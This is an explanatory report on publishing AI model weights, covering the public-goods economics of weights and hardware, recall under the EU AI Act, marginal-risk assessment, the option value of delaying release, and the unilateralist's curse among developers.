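# Published AI model weights, the limits of recall, and who can still act

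## What it means to publish a model's weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, which determine what it produces for any input. A developer publishes the weights by putting the files that hold them where anyone can download them. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can then run the model, alter it or pass it on, even without the developer's consent. Hundreds of such models are now available, and people disagree about which ones their developers should have released. Part of the disagreement is about what anyone could do if a release turned out badly. The terms used to discuss this question come from machine learning, the economics of public goods, European product law and a 1961 article about city government around Los Angeles.

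### Weights, code and licence

To train a language model, a developer runs it on text split into trillions of short pieces called tokens and adjusts its weights, which are numbers, until the outputs come closer to some objective. The weights hold most of what the model gains from training, but they are of no use alone. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, noted in its 2024 report on published weights that a model's performance also depends on its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. A usable release therefore contains the weight files, the architecture and the code for running the two together. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines an AI model as the combination of these three things. A release may also include documentation, evaluation materials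 and training data, according to OpenMDW (2026), a Linux Foundation project that offers a licence written for AI models.

The licence sets out what the developer permits. Some developers choose a standard software licence such as Apache-2.0, which allows nearly any use, and others write their own terms. According to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under its own licence on 4 September 2026, and IFM released K2-Horizon, a model with 375 billion weights, under Apache-2.0 the same day. A licence can forbid particular uses, but NTIA observed that such terms are hard to enforce, and someone who ignores them can still run the model.

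An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer keeps other parts private. A hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, runs only on its provider's servers. Users send inputs over the internet, through a web page or an API (a channel by which one program calls another), and receive outputs without holding the weights. The provider can monitor how people use the model, block an account, or replace the model overnight.

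The developer of an open-weight model gives up those powers, which benefits the people who run it. A hospital or a bank can keep its data on its own machines and keep running the version it has tested. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data, such as text in a language the original developer neglected. A malicious user can use the same technique to remove the safeguards that the developer trained in, and then distribute the altered model freely. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company too, so the two kinds of model differ less in daily use than they seem to. But if one host shuts these users out, they can go to another or run the model themselves.

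"Open-weight" is also a weaker term than "open-source". The Open Source Initiative requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source system for any purpose without asking permission. An AI system must therefore come with its weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data themselves need not always be public, because a developer may have used material that it cannot lawfully share. The Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise or forget it, which nobody could have done with the weights alone. The distinction matters a great deal for scrutiny but much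 less for control over copies, since people can run or fine-tune a model without its original training data.

Someone who has a model's weights still needs the hardware to run them. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. They take up 810 gigabytes at the original two bytes per weight, or 405 at a reduced precision of one byte, and either version fits on a single consumer hard drive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum for running the reduced version at eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost at least $200,000 in total at the time, and the minimum for the full version with its longest inputs at twelve. People without that money can rent machines by the hour or use a smaller model. *Beyond Release* mentions one with 8 billion weights, trained to imitate DeepSeek's much larger R1, that runs on a personal computer.

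### Goods that people can share and goods they can fence off

Economists sort goods into four kinds by two properties, rivalry and excludability. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and non-rival if it does not. A good is excludable if someone can keep others from using it at a reasonable cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces the modern use of rivalry to Paul Samuelson's work in 1954 and of excludability to Richard Musgrave's in 1959.

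| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a bowl of rice | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema | Public good: a street light |

Whether a good is "public" in this sense does not depend on who owns it or pays for it. A good's place in the table can also change. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to a radio broadcast, but digital technology has since made it possible to shut out people who have not paid. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, explained that rivalry depends on technology alone, while excludability depends on both technology and law. A weight file is always non-rival, but it is excludable only as long as the developer keeps it private. Other parts of an AI system, especially the processors, belong elsewhere in the table.

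Samuelson's 1954 paper also gave a rule for how much of a public good a society should supply. With a private good such as rice, each buyer goes on buying until one more bowl is worth no more to that buyer than it costs. A street light serves everybody on the street at once, so the worth of one more light is the total of what it is worth to each resident. Society should therefore go on supplying a public good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefit, the benefit each person gets from one more unit, equals the marginal cost of producing that unit:

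MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Each additional unit is worth more to the residents together than it costs until that quantity is reached, and less after that. Only the benefits need to be added up. Macmillan's textbook section *Public Goods* explains that many people consume the same unit at once, but it costs no more to produce than a unit of any other good.

Private buyers tend to buy less than this amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 to set up and is worth 100 each to two people, Bob and Sally. The station is worth building because its total value is 200, and if they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. But if Sally pays for it alone, Bob listens free and gains the full 100. If Sally does not pay, Bob would lose 50 by paying alone. Bob does better by not paying whatever Sally does, and Sally is in the same position, so the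 station is never built. Taxation is the usual remedy, and Samuelson's condition is a standard for judging the decision, but it is hard to apply exactly because the government has to know what the good is worth to each person, and people have a reason to understate it.

The same reasoning applies to harms. A public bad is a harm that one person can suffer without reducing what others suffer, and from which nobody can shield individuals at a bearable cost. Suppose a chimney's smoke reaches two neighbours, a filter costs 150, and each neighbour would pay 100 for clean air. The arithmetic is the same as for the radio station, because removing a public bad is itself a public good. Once anyone has paid for the filter, both neighbours breathe the cleaner air. A society should therefore keep reducing a public bad until the sum of everyone's marginal benefit from a further reduction equals its marginal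 cost, which will usually leave some of the harm in place. It will tend to do less than this if each party decides alone, because a country that spends money to reduce a worldwide harm, for example, bears the whole cost but receives only its own share of the benefit.

A published model can benefit some people and harm others. It may give a clinic a free tool and also help a fraudster steal from his victims. The economist James Buchanan allowed for such mixed effects in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter on the Econlib website, where the "enjoyment" of a public good may be "positive or negative". Judging a release therefore requires counting both its benefits and its harms. The harm to count is the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. NTIA adopted this measure in 2024 for benefits as well as risks, but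 warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

### Made once, used any number of times

The central premise of Romer's 1990 paper on economic growth is that instructions differ from other economic goods. Once someone has paid to work them out, people can use them repeatedly at no additional cost. In Romer's example, a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive needs a second factory and a second set of workers to double its output, but not a second design. A design has to be stored on a physical object, such as paper or a disk, but Romer argues that copying it costs a trivial amount compared with creating it, which is enough for the premise to hold. Model weights fit this description closely, with training corresponding to the engineering hours and downloading to copying the design.

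If competition drove the price of a design down to the cost of one more copy, the firm would never recover what it spent on engineering, which gives developers a motive to keep their weights private. Romer later discussed companies whose secret designs had allegedly been stolen, and noted that they could all still use those designs. Du Pont, for example, could still make Lycra by its secret process. For the same reason, a person who returns a copy of a file may have given up nothing if another copy remains on a second disk.

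### Withdrawal and recall

A manufacturer with a dangerous product on the shelves has to stop selling it and get back the ones already sold. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies both ideas to AI systems. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being "made available on the market". It defines recall as any measure that aims to return a system already made available to deployers to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The European Union amended the Act in 2026 and left both definitions unchanged.

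Three features of this wording affect published weights. Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so a recall that reaches only one copy in a thousand still counts as a recall. Both apply to AI systems, and the Act separately defines a general-purpose AI model as something that others can build into systems. Finally, a "deployer" does not include a person who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity, so the definition of recall does not cover a hobbyist with a copy at home.

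Withdrawal of a model's weights means stopping further distribution from a given source, as when a developer deletes the files from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. This is easy for whoever controls the source. Recall means getting back, deleting or disabling the copies that others already hold, which is harder because it requires finding those copies, and no complete list of their holders exists. The Artifacts Hub counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 soon after its release, but download counts are a poor guide to how many people have a model, since one person may download it many times and then pass it to others by routes that no platform counts. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a protocol by which users fetch pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there was no central source to shut down.

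Local recall remains possible. This is an attempt at recall by one body that has authority only over its own territory, platform or contracts. A cloud company can remove a model from the machines it rents out, and a state can order the firms under its jurisdiction to delete their copies. Either may succeed completely within its reach and leave every other copy untouched.

### Many centres of decision

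Political scientists studied this sort of mismatch long before anyone published model weights. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) wrote about American metropolitan areas, where cities, counties and special districts each governed part of what was in practice a single community. They proposed to regard this arrangement as a "polycentric" political system, one with many formally independent centres of decision-making. Reformers of the time called it chaos and wanted one large government for each region. Ostrom and colleagues thought researchers should investigate case by case whether such centres ignore one another, compete or cooperate. Here, a centre of decision-making is a body that can decide for itself within its own reach, such as a developer, a hosting platform, a cloud company or a state.

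They argued that a government can control a problem only if its boundaries take in the events that produce it, so they did not hold that many small centres are always better. Their example of a failure was smog in Pasadena. The city suffered badly from it, but its air came from the whole of southern California, and no city there was large enough to deal with the problem. The counties set up air pollution control districts, but these also proved inadequate, and the state took on a growing part of the work.

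Each step in that history moved the problem up to a larger government that already existed, but a country confronted with a harmful open-weight model has no such government above it. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, define a polycentric system more strictly than the 1961 article did, as many centres with limited and autonomous powers under an overarching set of rules. No set of rules yet binds every centre that could hold or host a copy of published weights. The smog also stayed over one part of one state, whereas copies of a model can be in any number of countries at once, and every copy is as good as the original.

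## Sorting the parts of an AI system by who can copy, use and block them

Whether one of these centres can limit a model depends first on which part of the system it tries to control. A state can ration processors, a cloud company can refuse customers, and a developer can guard its weights or keep its training data private. The parts differ in rivalry and excludability, so a measure that works on one may achieve nothing on another. When a state seizes a processor, the owner can no longer use it and somebody else can. Deleting one copy of a published file gives nobody else anything, and the owner can download another. A centre therefore needs to classify the part before it chooses a measure.

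| Part | Rival? | Excludable? | What makes it so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights kept secret | No | Yes, while the secret holds | Any number of machines can run the same file, but only the developer has it |
| Published weights | No | No, apart from some legal limits | Anyone can download the file and pass it on; a licence restrains only those whom a court can reach |
| Hosted access | Only when the servers are busy | Yes | Users share the provider's processors, and the provider can close an account |
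| Chips and electricity | Yes | Yes | A processor at work on one job is not free for another, and its owner can lock the door |
| Training data | No | Private data yes, public web text hardly | Many developers can train on the same data, but a holder can encrypt its own |
| Written know-how | No | Until someone publishes or leaks it | One paper or program serves every reader |
| Skilled people | Yes | Their time yes, their knowledge only partly | Nobody can work two jobs in the same hour, but engineers take what they know to the next employer |
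| Safety updates | No | Yes on hosted models, no once published | One fix serves every copy, but people who hold an old copy can decline it |

### The parts that anyone can copy

Anything that a computer can store as a string of ones and zeros is non-rival. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, call all such things information and divide them into ideas, which are instructions for making something, and data, which are everything else. A million labelled photographs are data. The program that steers a self-driving car is an idea, because it consists of forecasting rules whose parameters engineers estimated from data. The weights of a language model are parameters of the same kind, and one set can run on any number of machines, just as one driving program can steer a million cars at once.

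Model weights are non-rival, meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others, from the moment training ends, before the developer decides anything about release. A company with secret weights already runs identical copies on many of its own servers. Publishing the weights changes only their excludability, which is the developer's ability to keep others from using them. A leak has the same effect once one outsider has the file and is willing to share it.

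A licence can restore a little of the lost control. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. The programmer Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the model's licence requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to models and earns, with its affiliates, more than $20 million over twelve months. A business of that size has an address and paying customers, so Moonshot can find it and sue if it breaks the terms. The condition does not affect a person who runs a downloaded copy in private and sells nothing.

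Data are as non-rival as weights but often easier to fence off. Jones and Tonetti point out that ideas spread as engineers change jobs, whereas a firm can encrypt a large dataset and monitor who uses it. The idea of machine learning is public, for example, but each carmaker keeps its own driving data to itself. In the version of the paper published a year later, Jones and Tonetti (2020) argue that firms may hoard data because they fear that a competitor will use them to take their place. A simple model from the working paper explains what this costs:

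Yᵢ = Dᵢ^η × Lᵢ

Yᵢ is the output of firm i, Lᵢ is its labour, Dᵢ is the data it can use, and η is a positive number that measures how strongly output depends on data. A firm that doubles its labour doubles its output without needing a second dataset. If it doubles its data as well, output rises by a factor of 2 × 2^η, or about 2.14 if η is 0.1. Firms have to divide the available workers among themselves, but they can all use the same data, so sharing raises D for one firm without lowering it for any other. Jones and Tonetti give the example of software that diagnoses skin cancer. If each hospital trains it only on its own patients' images, every hospital's software is worse than it would be if they shared their images, which they could do without losing any.

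The same reasoning is the economic case for publishing weights. Preventing some people from using the weights leaves no more for others, so a developer needs another reason to restrict access, such as recovering the cost of training or preventing harm.

Others can copy and use written know-how once it is published, just as they can with weights. Moonshot published FlashKDA, code that speeds up one of K3's calculations, and the vLLM team built it into vLLM, free software for running models on servers. An independent engineer, Shikhar Mishra, then published a faster version, and the vLLM team tested and adopted the improvements within a day, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Moonshot could then use the improved version too.

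### The parts that run out

Processors and electricity are private goods, like the bowl of rice. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies the ways communities can manage AI resources together. It puts the computing power behind the most advanced models at the "highly rival" end of the scale and notes that only a handful of firms and states have the necessary processor clusters.

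An engineer's time is rival too, and an employer can buy all of it. The engineer's knowledge is harder to keep within one firm. When an engineer leaves for a competitor, both firms have the ideas, because the former colleagues still know them. A ban on hiring can slow this spread, but it cannot remove knowledge people already have.

Hosted access combines a non-rival file with rival servers. While the provider's servers have spare capacity, one more customer takes nothing from the others, so hosted access is a club good. As the servers fill up, it becomes closer to a private good, and the provider has to choose between faster replies and serving more users. According to vLLM, the arrangement of processors that gives each K3 user the quickest replies produces less text in total, and the arrangement that serves the most users can slow each of them down.

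Safety updates fit the scheme least well. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the hosted Claude models, has argued that developers who release weights can no longer revoke access or update safeguards. A developer can publish an improved version, and a single file would be enough for every user, but people who hold the old version need not install the new one. Excludability describes whether a supplier can keep people from using a good, whereas here the supplier wants people to use it, and those whom the update would restrain have the most reason to refuse.

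### What it takes to copy a model and to run one

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, and with eight bits to a byte, they should take up:

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Over a connection that carries one gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, copying them should take:

1.4 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁹ = 11,200 seconds, or about 3.1 hours

The real files are somewhat larger. Willison gives their size as 1.56 terabytes, which raises the copying time to about 3.5 hours. They are larger partly because Moonshot stored only some of the weights at four bits and the rest at sixteen, according to *Kimi K3*, Unsloth's guide to running the model. On a connection a hundred times slower, the download would take about two weeks, so posting a hard drive could be faster.

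Running K3 is much harder. The model has 896 groups of weights, or "experts", and uses 16 for each token, so it calculates with only about 104 billion weights at a time, according to its Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be in memory for the model to run at a reasonable speed. vLLM found that K3 barely fits on one DGX B300, an Nvidia server with eight accelerators (processors for this type of calculation), and that it needs at least sixteen of Nvidia's B200 accelerators. vLLM's installation guide, *Kimi K3*, recommends several servers for production traffic.

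People can also rent the hardware. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 accelerators at $64 an hour, and had it answering requests eleven minutes after starting the software. At that rate, a year of continuous use would cost about $560,000 and five hours $320. The hardware is therefore a much greater obstacle to a hospital that wants K3 day and night than to someone with one short task, honest or criminal.

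Compression lowers the requirement further, at some loss of quality. Unsloth's smallest version is 594 gigabytes and needs about 610 gigabytes of memory, which a very expensive desktop machine can provide. Its most likely next token matches the full model's about 79% of the time.

A smaller model removes most of the difficulty. In August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, which has about 27 billion weights. The usual four-bit file is 17.77 gigabytes, according to the Hugging Face page *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, and takes about 2.4 minutes to copy over the same one-gigabit connection. At exactly four bits per weight, it would be 13.5 gigabytes. The page belongs to a user who converted Alibaba's weights into more than two dozen files of different sizes, the smallest 9.39 gigabytes. The page recommends choosing a file one or two gigabytes smaller than the graphics processor's memory, so by that rule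 20 gigabytes of memory is enough for the usual file.

*Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) describes running a version of about that size on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. The model produced 15 to 30 tokens a second, against 74 for OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol. One drawing took 21 minutes at the default setting, which makes the model reason at length before it answers, and just over two minutes with reasoning switched off. The model was slow, but it worked without an internet connection and could write and test software.

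Despite its small size, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on an index of general ability from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights (Willison, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, 2026).

Copying did not limit the use of either model, and it is hard to think of a published model for which it would. Running the model was a constraint for K3 but barely one for Qwen. Even for K3, this constraint applies mainly to people who want to run their own copy, since seven companies were selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of release, most of them at Moonshot's own price. A measure aimed at large servers or hosting companies could therefore affect many K3 users but would miss anyone who runs Qwen on a laptop.

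### Whether an open-weight model is a public good

People disagree about whether open-weight models are public goods because copying a model is different from running it. In July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Amodei wrote in a post for Anthropic that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "are a public good" because they cost nothing apart from the computing power to run them and provide value to businesses, developers and researchers.

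Amodei's exception for dangerous models does not follow from the economic definition. A published model that helps people make weapons is just as non-rival and non-excludable as one that helps them translate letters, though the uses differ in value. Releasing a dangerous model can create a public bad, because the properties that spread the benefits of a harmless model also spread the harm.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) treats his other exception, for computing power, as decisive. It describes weights alone as "inert" because somebody still has to supply processors, further training, tools and an interface before most people can use them. It therefore classes the most advanced models as "impure public goods" or club goods, and compares them to a library whose books are free to everyone but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers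 have to hire a private guide to find anything. The paper argues that publishing weights does not by itself provide a public good, and that governments should pay for the machines and institutions that would make the weights useful to everyone.

A reasonable objection is that a radio broadcast is a standard example of a public good, although nobody can hear it without a radio. If needing another product disqualified a good, few public goods would remain. Tan and colleagues could answer that a radio is cheap and a server for K3 is not. That is a good answer for K3 but a weaker one for small models. They wrote in 2025 that open weights were unusable to all but "a small elite" with the necessary money and engineering skill, but a year later a well-equipped laptop could run Qwen 3.8 27B.

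A model's size also affects how much poorer countries can gain from it. In *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), carried by Guangming Online, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua presented K3 and similar releases as a way to close a worldwide "intelligence gap". It also reported that AI Singapore, a programme backed by Singapore's government, chose Qwen as the basis for its latest regional model. The programme benefited from Qwen's publication because it could start from weights that others had already paid to train. A country without large data centres has less to gain from K3, unless it rents machines from a country that has them.

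Garrido-Merchán's objection concerns rules rather than costs. Economists since Ostrom have distinguished a commons, which a defined community manages under its own rules, from a resource that anyone may take from without rules. On that distinction, weights that anyone can download without joining or owing anything are open to all but are not a commons. Copying them uses nothing up, but hosting the files, documenting them and defending the licence take labour and machines, which are rival. Garrido-Merchán classifies data, computing power and energy as well as models, and names the shortage of computing power as one of the main limits on sharing AI as a commons. If AI is to be a commons in this sense, people need published weights and also shared arrangements for data and processors, such as the publicly funded supercomputers of the European Union's EuroHPC programme.

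Supporters of open release seem to agree in part that weights alone are not enough. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter's text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), credits earlier open-source software with creating "a shared foundation of knowledge" for engineers. But the signatories also asked for wider access to computing power and for investment in shared datasets and tools, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*.

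Much of the dispute goes away once it is clear which good each side means. The published file is a public good in the economists' sense, but the use of a very large model is not, because it depends on machines that are rival and excludable. Tan and colleagues' argument is strongest for a third good, the supply of future models. In May 2025, people were downloading Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about 6 million times a month, and a similarly sized version of Ai2's Olmo about 29,000 times. The public was relying on a file that a private company had paid for, and no rule required Meta to publish the next one.

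### How exclusion leaks around hosted models

A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can still lose control of how they are used, most obviously through theft. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice for some time. If the thief shares the weights, they are as hard to contain as published ones.

Distillation means training a new model to imitate another by using the other model's outputs. The new developer can collect these outputs through ordinary accounts, without breaking in or seeing the original weights. A provider can decide who receives its model's outputs, but it has little power over what recipients do with them. Distillation does leave traces, such as accounts, payments and unusual volumes of requests, which can help the provider detect and block it.

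How much escapes this way is disputed. Amodei wrote in the Anthropic post that distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch, and that it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the leading American models, though not level with them. Anthropic has an interest in the matter. It sells hosted models, and in February 2026 it alleged that Moonshot had used 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to train its Kimi models, according to the software executive Govrin in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*.

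K3's results are consistent with that allegation but do not prove it. According to Guangming Online, Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in July 2026, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot attributes the model's performance to its own design, which it says made training about 2.5 times as efficient as the previous Kimi's. The ranking is consistent with either explanation, and both could be partly right.

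However much distillation contributed to K3, it can let one company pass a hosted model's abilities on to everyone. A provider that catches a customer distilling its model can close the customer's accounts and stop further copying of the model's behaviour. But if the customer has already published the new model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them keeps those abilities.

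## Deciding on a release that cannot be undone

A developer that hosts a model can still publish its weights later, but cannot take them back once they are published. Before publishing, the developer therefore has to work out what the model can do, what people can already do without it, what the developer would learn by waiting, and who else might publish an equally capable model in the meantime.

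### What the release would add

A provider can judge a hosted model with its filters and monitoring in place. Published weights come without these safeguards, so the developer has to consider the most a capable user could get out of the model after altering it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends estimating this worst case by tampering with the model before release. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, wrote the framework with the developer Z.ai. It sets a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities in open-weight models than in hosted ones, because more kinds of people can modify open-weight models, and the developer can't see them do it.

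Such tests reveal a danger more easily than they rule one out. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). That month, Anthropic reported that it could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

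A dangerous ability does not by itself make the marginal risk of a release high. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step assessment of marginal risk, based on threat analysis in computer security. The assessor first names a threat and the people who might carry it out, describes how much of the harm already happens without open models, and lists the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily new defences could counter the increase, and states the remaining uncertainties.

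Kapoor and colleagues used the method to assess two threats, and found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of other people and low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws. People made such images with Photoshop long before AI, but a fine-tuned image model lets someone with no skill produce them of a particular person on a laptop or even a phone, and defences looked difficult. Attackers and defenders had already used automated tools to find software flaws for years, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024 and applies to the models of that time. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six could still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

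Developers now compare a model with existing ones to decide how much checking its release needs. Tse and colleagues call for the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit if an open-weight model would exceed the best hosted models, standard tests if it would match them, and lighter measures if it is well behind. OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2025 before it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones.

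Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that this approach relies on "a moving target". Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can add up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning. If each of ten releases raised the probability of some harm by 5% over the previous level, the total increase would be 63%, although every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to also review the cumulative trend periodically. Kapoor and colleagues had already noted that their method was not a complete rule for release decisions, because it does not weigh benefits against risks, consider what is lost by withholding a model, or cover harms that nobody has thought of.

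Assessments can also disagree because they assume different attackers. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve developers and found undefined terms such as "low-skilled actor" and several policies that described no attacker at all. Magic, an exception, specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which have the most reason to think about attackers because they publish their weights, had disclosed almost nothing about the attackers they assume. Zhang writes that unless developers assume the same attacker, each measures change from a different baseline.

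Zhang's remedy is a profile that assessors fill in before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. It covers skill with AI, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Equipment has four levels and the others have five. Money ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. These levels allow 12,500 profiles, so a developer still has to choose the few that matter. The profile makes that choice visible, but Zhang leaves the question of how much risk is acceptable to later work.

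### What waiting is worth

A simple comparison of average gains and losses leaves out the value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher introduced this value for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry published the same idea that year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with the example of a forest. A government can preserve the forest now and still clear it for farming next year, but it cannot reverse the clearing. If the government will learn in the meantime how valuable the forest is, waiting lets it choose the better use. Economists call the gain from keeping that choice open the quasi-option value, or often just the option value.

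An invented example shows how this works for a model. Suppose a release will turn out well with probability 0.8, for a gain to society of 10, or badly with probability 0.2, for a loss of 30. On average, releasing now is worth:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

The developer could instead wait until it knows which case holds, at a cost of 10% of the gain. It would then publish in the good case, for a gain of 9, and withhold the model in the bad case, for neither gain nor loss:

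0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2

The option value is the difference, 5.2. It is this large because a bad release would be permanent. If a recall could cut the loss from 30 to 3, releasing now would be slightly better than waiting:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4

Waiting remains better unless recall brings the loss below 4, so the recall would have to work very well. The provider of a hosted model can come close to that level of recall because it can switch the model off, so it has less reason to wait than a developer about to publish weights.

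Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives the general result from an inequality:

E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

A is the value of publishing later, B is the value of withholding, and E is the average over the possible cases. The left side is the value when the developer learns which case holds and then takes the better action, which is 7.2 in the example. The right side is the value when it must choose one action for both cases. Withholding is worth 0 and publishing late is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30 = 1.2, so the right side is 1.2. A developer that learned nothing from the delay would get only 1.2, so it would do better to release at once, which is worth 2. Fisher likewise stresses that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting.

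Real tests catch only some dangers. If they caught half of the bad cases and never raised a false alarm, waiting would be worth 4.2. Waiting would still be better than releasing now if they caught only one in seven. When the possible loss is this large, even a fairly poor test can therefore justify a delay, though waiting without any testing is not justified.

The standard result also depends on how the information arrives. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would come with time, whatever the decision. Some facts about a model emerge only when many outsiders use it and find purposes and faults that its developer did not foresee. This is a good argument against keeping a model inside the company, but a weaker one against hosting it before releasing the weights, because outsiders can then try the model while the developer can still withdraw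 it.

Option value can also matter less than the ordinary estimates. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that option value justified preserving somewhat more forest, but that the forest's estimated worth had a much larger effect. A developer may likewise gain more from a better estimate of the possible loss than from a more refined theory of waiting.

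### Who else could publish

The example has so far had only one developer in it. Suppose that others will publish an equal model during the wait with probability 0.9, and that the benefit in the good case is the same whoever publishes. In the bad case, the developer's restraint then prevents the loss only one time in ten:

0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 30 = 1.8

Releasing now, at 2, is slightly better. This is the main objection to waiting, and it is correct if the probability really is that high. Below about 87%, waiting is still better. Weak tests and active rivals make each other's effect worse, because waiting prevents the harm only if the developer's tests catch the danger and nobody else publishes. If d is the share of bad cases that the tests catch and r is the probability that a rival publishes, then:

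Value of waiting = 1.2 + 6 × d × (1 − r)

If both are one half, waiting is worth 2.7, which is still more than 2 but much less than 7.2.

The probability r can be high even if every rival is careful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group whose members can each take some action that affects everyone. If the action is in fact harmful and each of N members wrongly judges it beneficial with probability p, the probability that at least one of them acts is:

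P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten holders of a dangerous model each independently have a 0.1 probability of wrongly releasing it, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The most optimistic member decides for the group, even though the group's average judgement may be excellent. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

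Each of the ten holders can use the same numbers to estimate r. The probability that at least one of the other nine wrongly releases is about 61%, and at that value waiting is worth about 3.5 and remains the better choice. If each of the nine had a 20% chance of error, r would be about 87% and the two choices would be almost equal. This reasoning can become self-fulfilling if all ten developers release because each expects the others to.

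Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, that the action has the same value whoever takes it, and that people's errors are independent. AI developers only partly meet these assumptions. They may rely on the same tests, and if all ten shared one test that failed 10% of the time, they would all make the same mistake and the probability of release would be 10% instead of 65%. But developers also have commercial reasons to publish, which could raise each one's chance of a wrong release. If that chance were 20% and their errors were independent, the probability of release would be 89%.

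"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which each member of a group becomes less willing to act alone. The members can share their data and reasoning before they decide. If they cannot communicate, each can demand a larger expected benefit before acting, just as sensible bidders at an auction bid below their own estimates because the winner has probably overestimated. The members can also let the group decide by following an existing law, holding a vote, or acting only if they think a majority would agree. If ten holders with independent errors needed six votes to release, the probability of a wrong release would fall from 65% to about one in 7,000.

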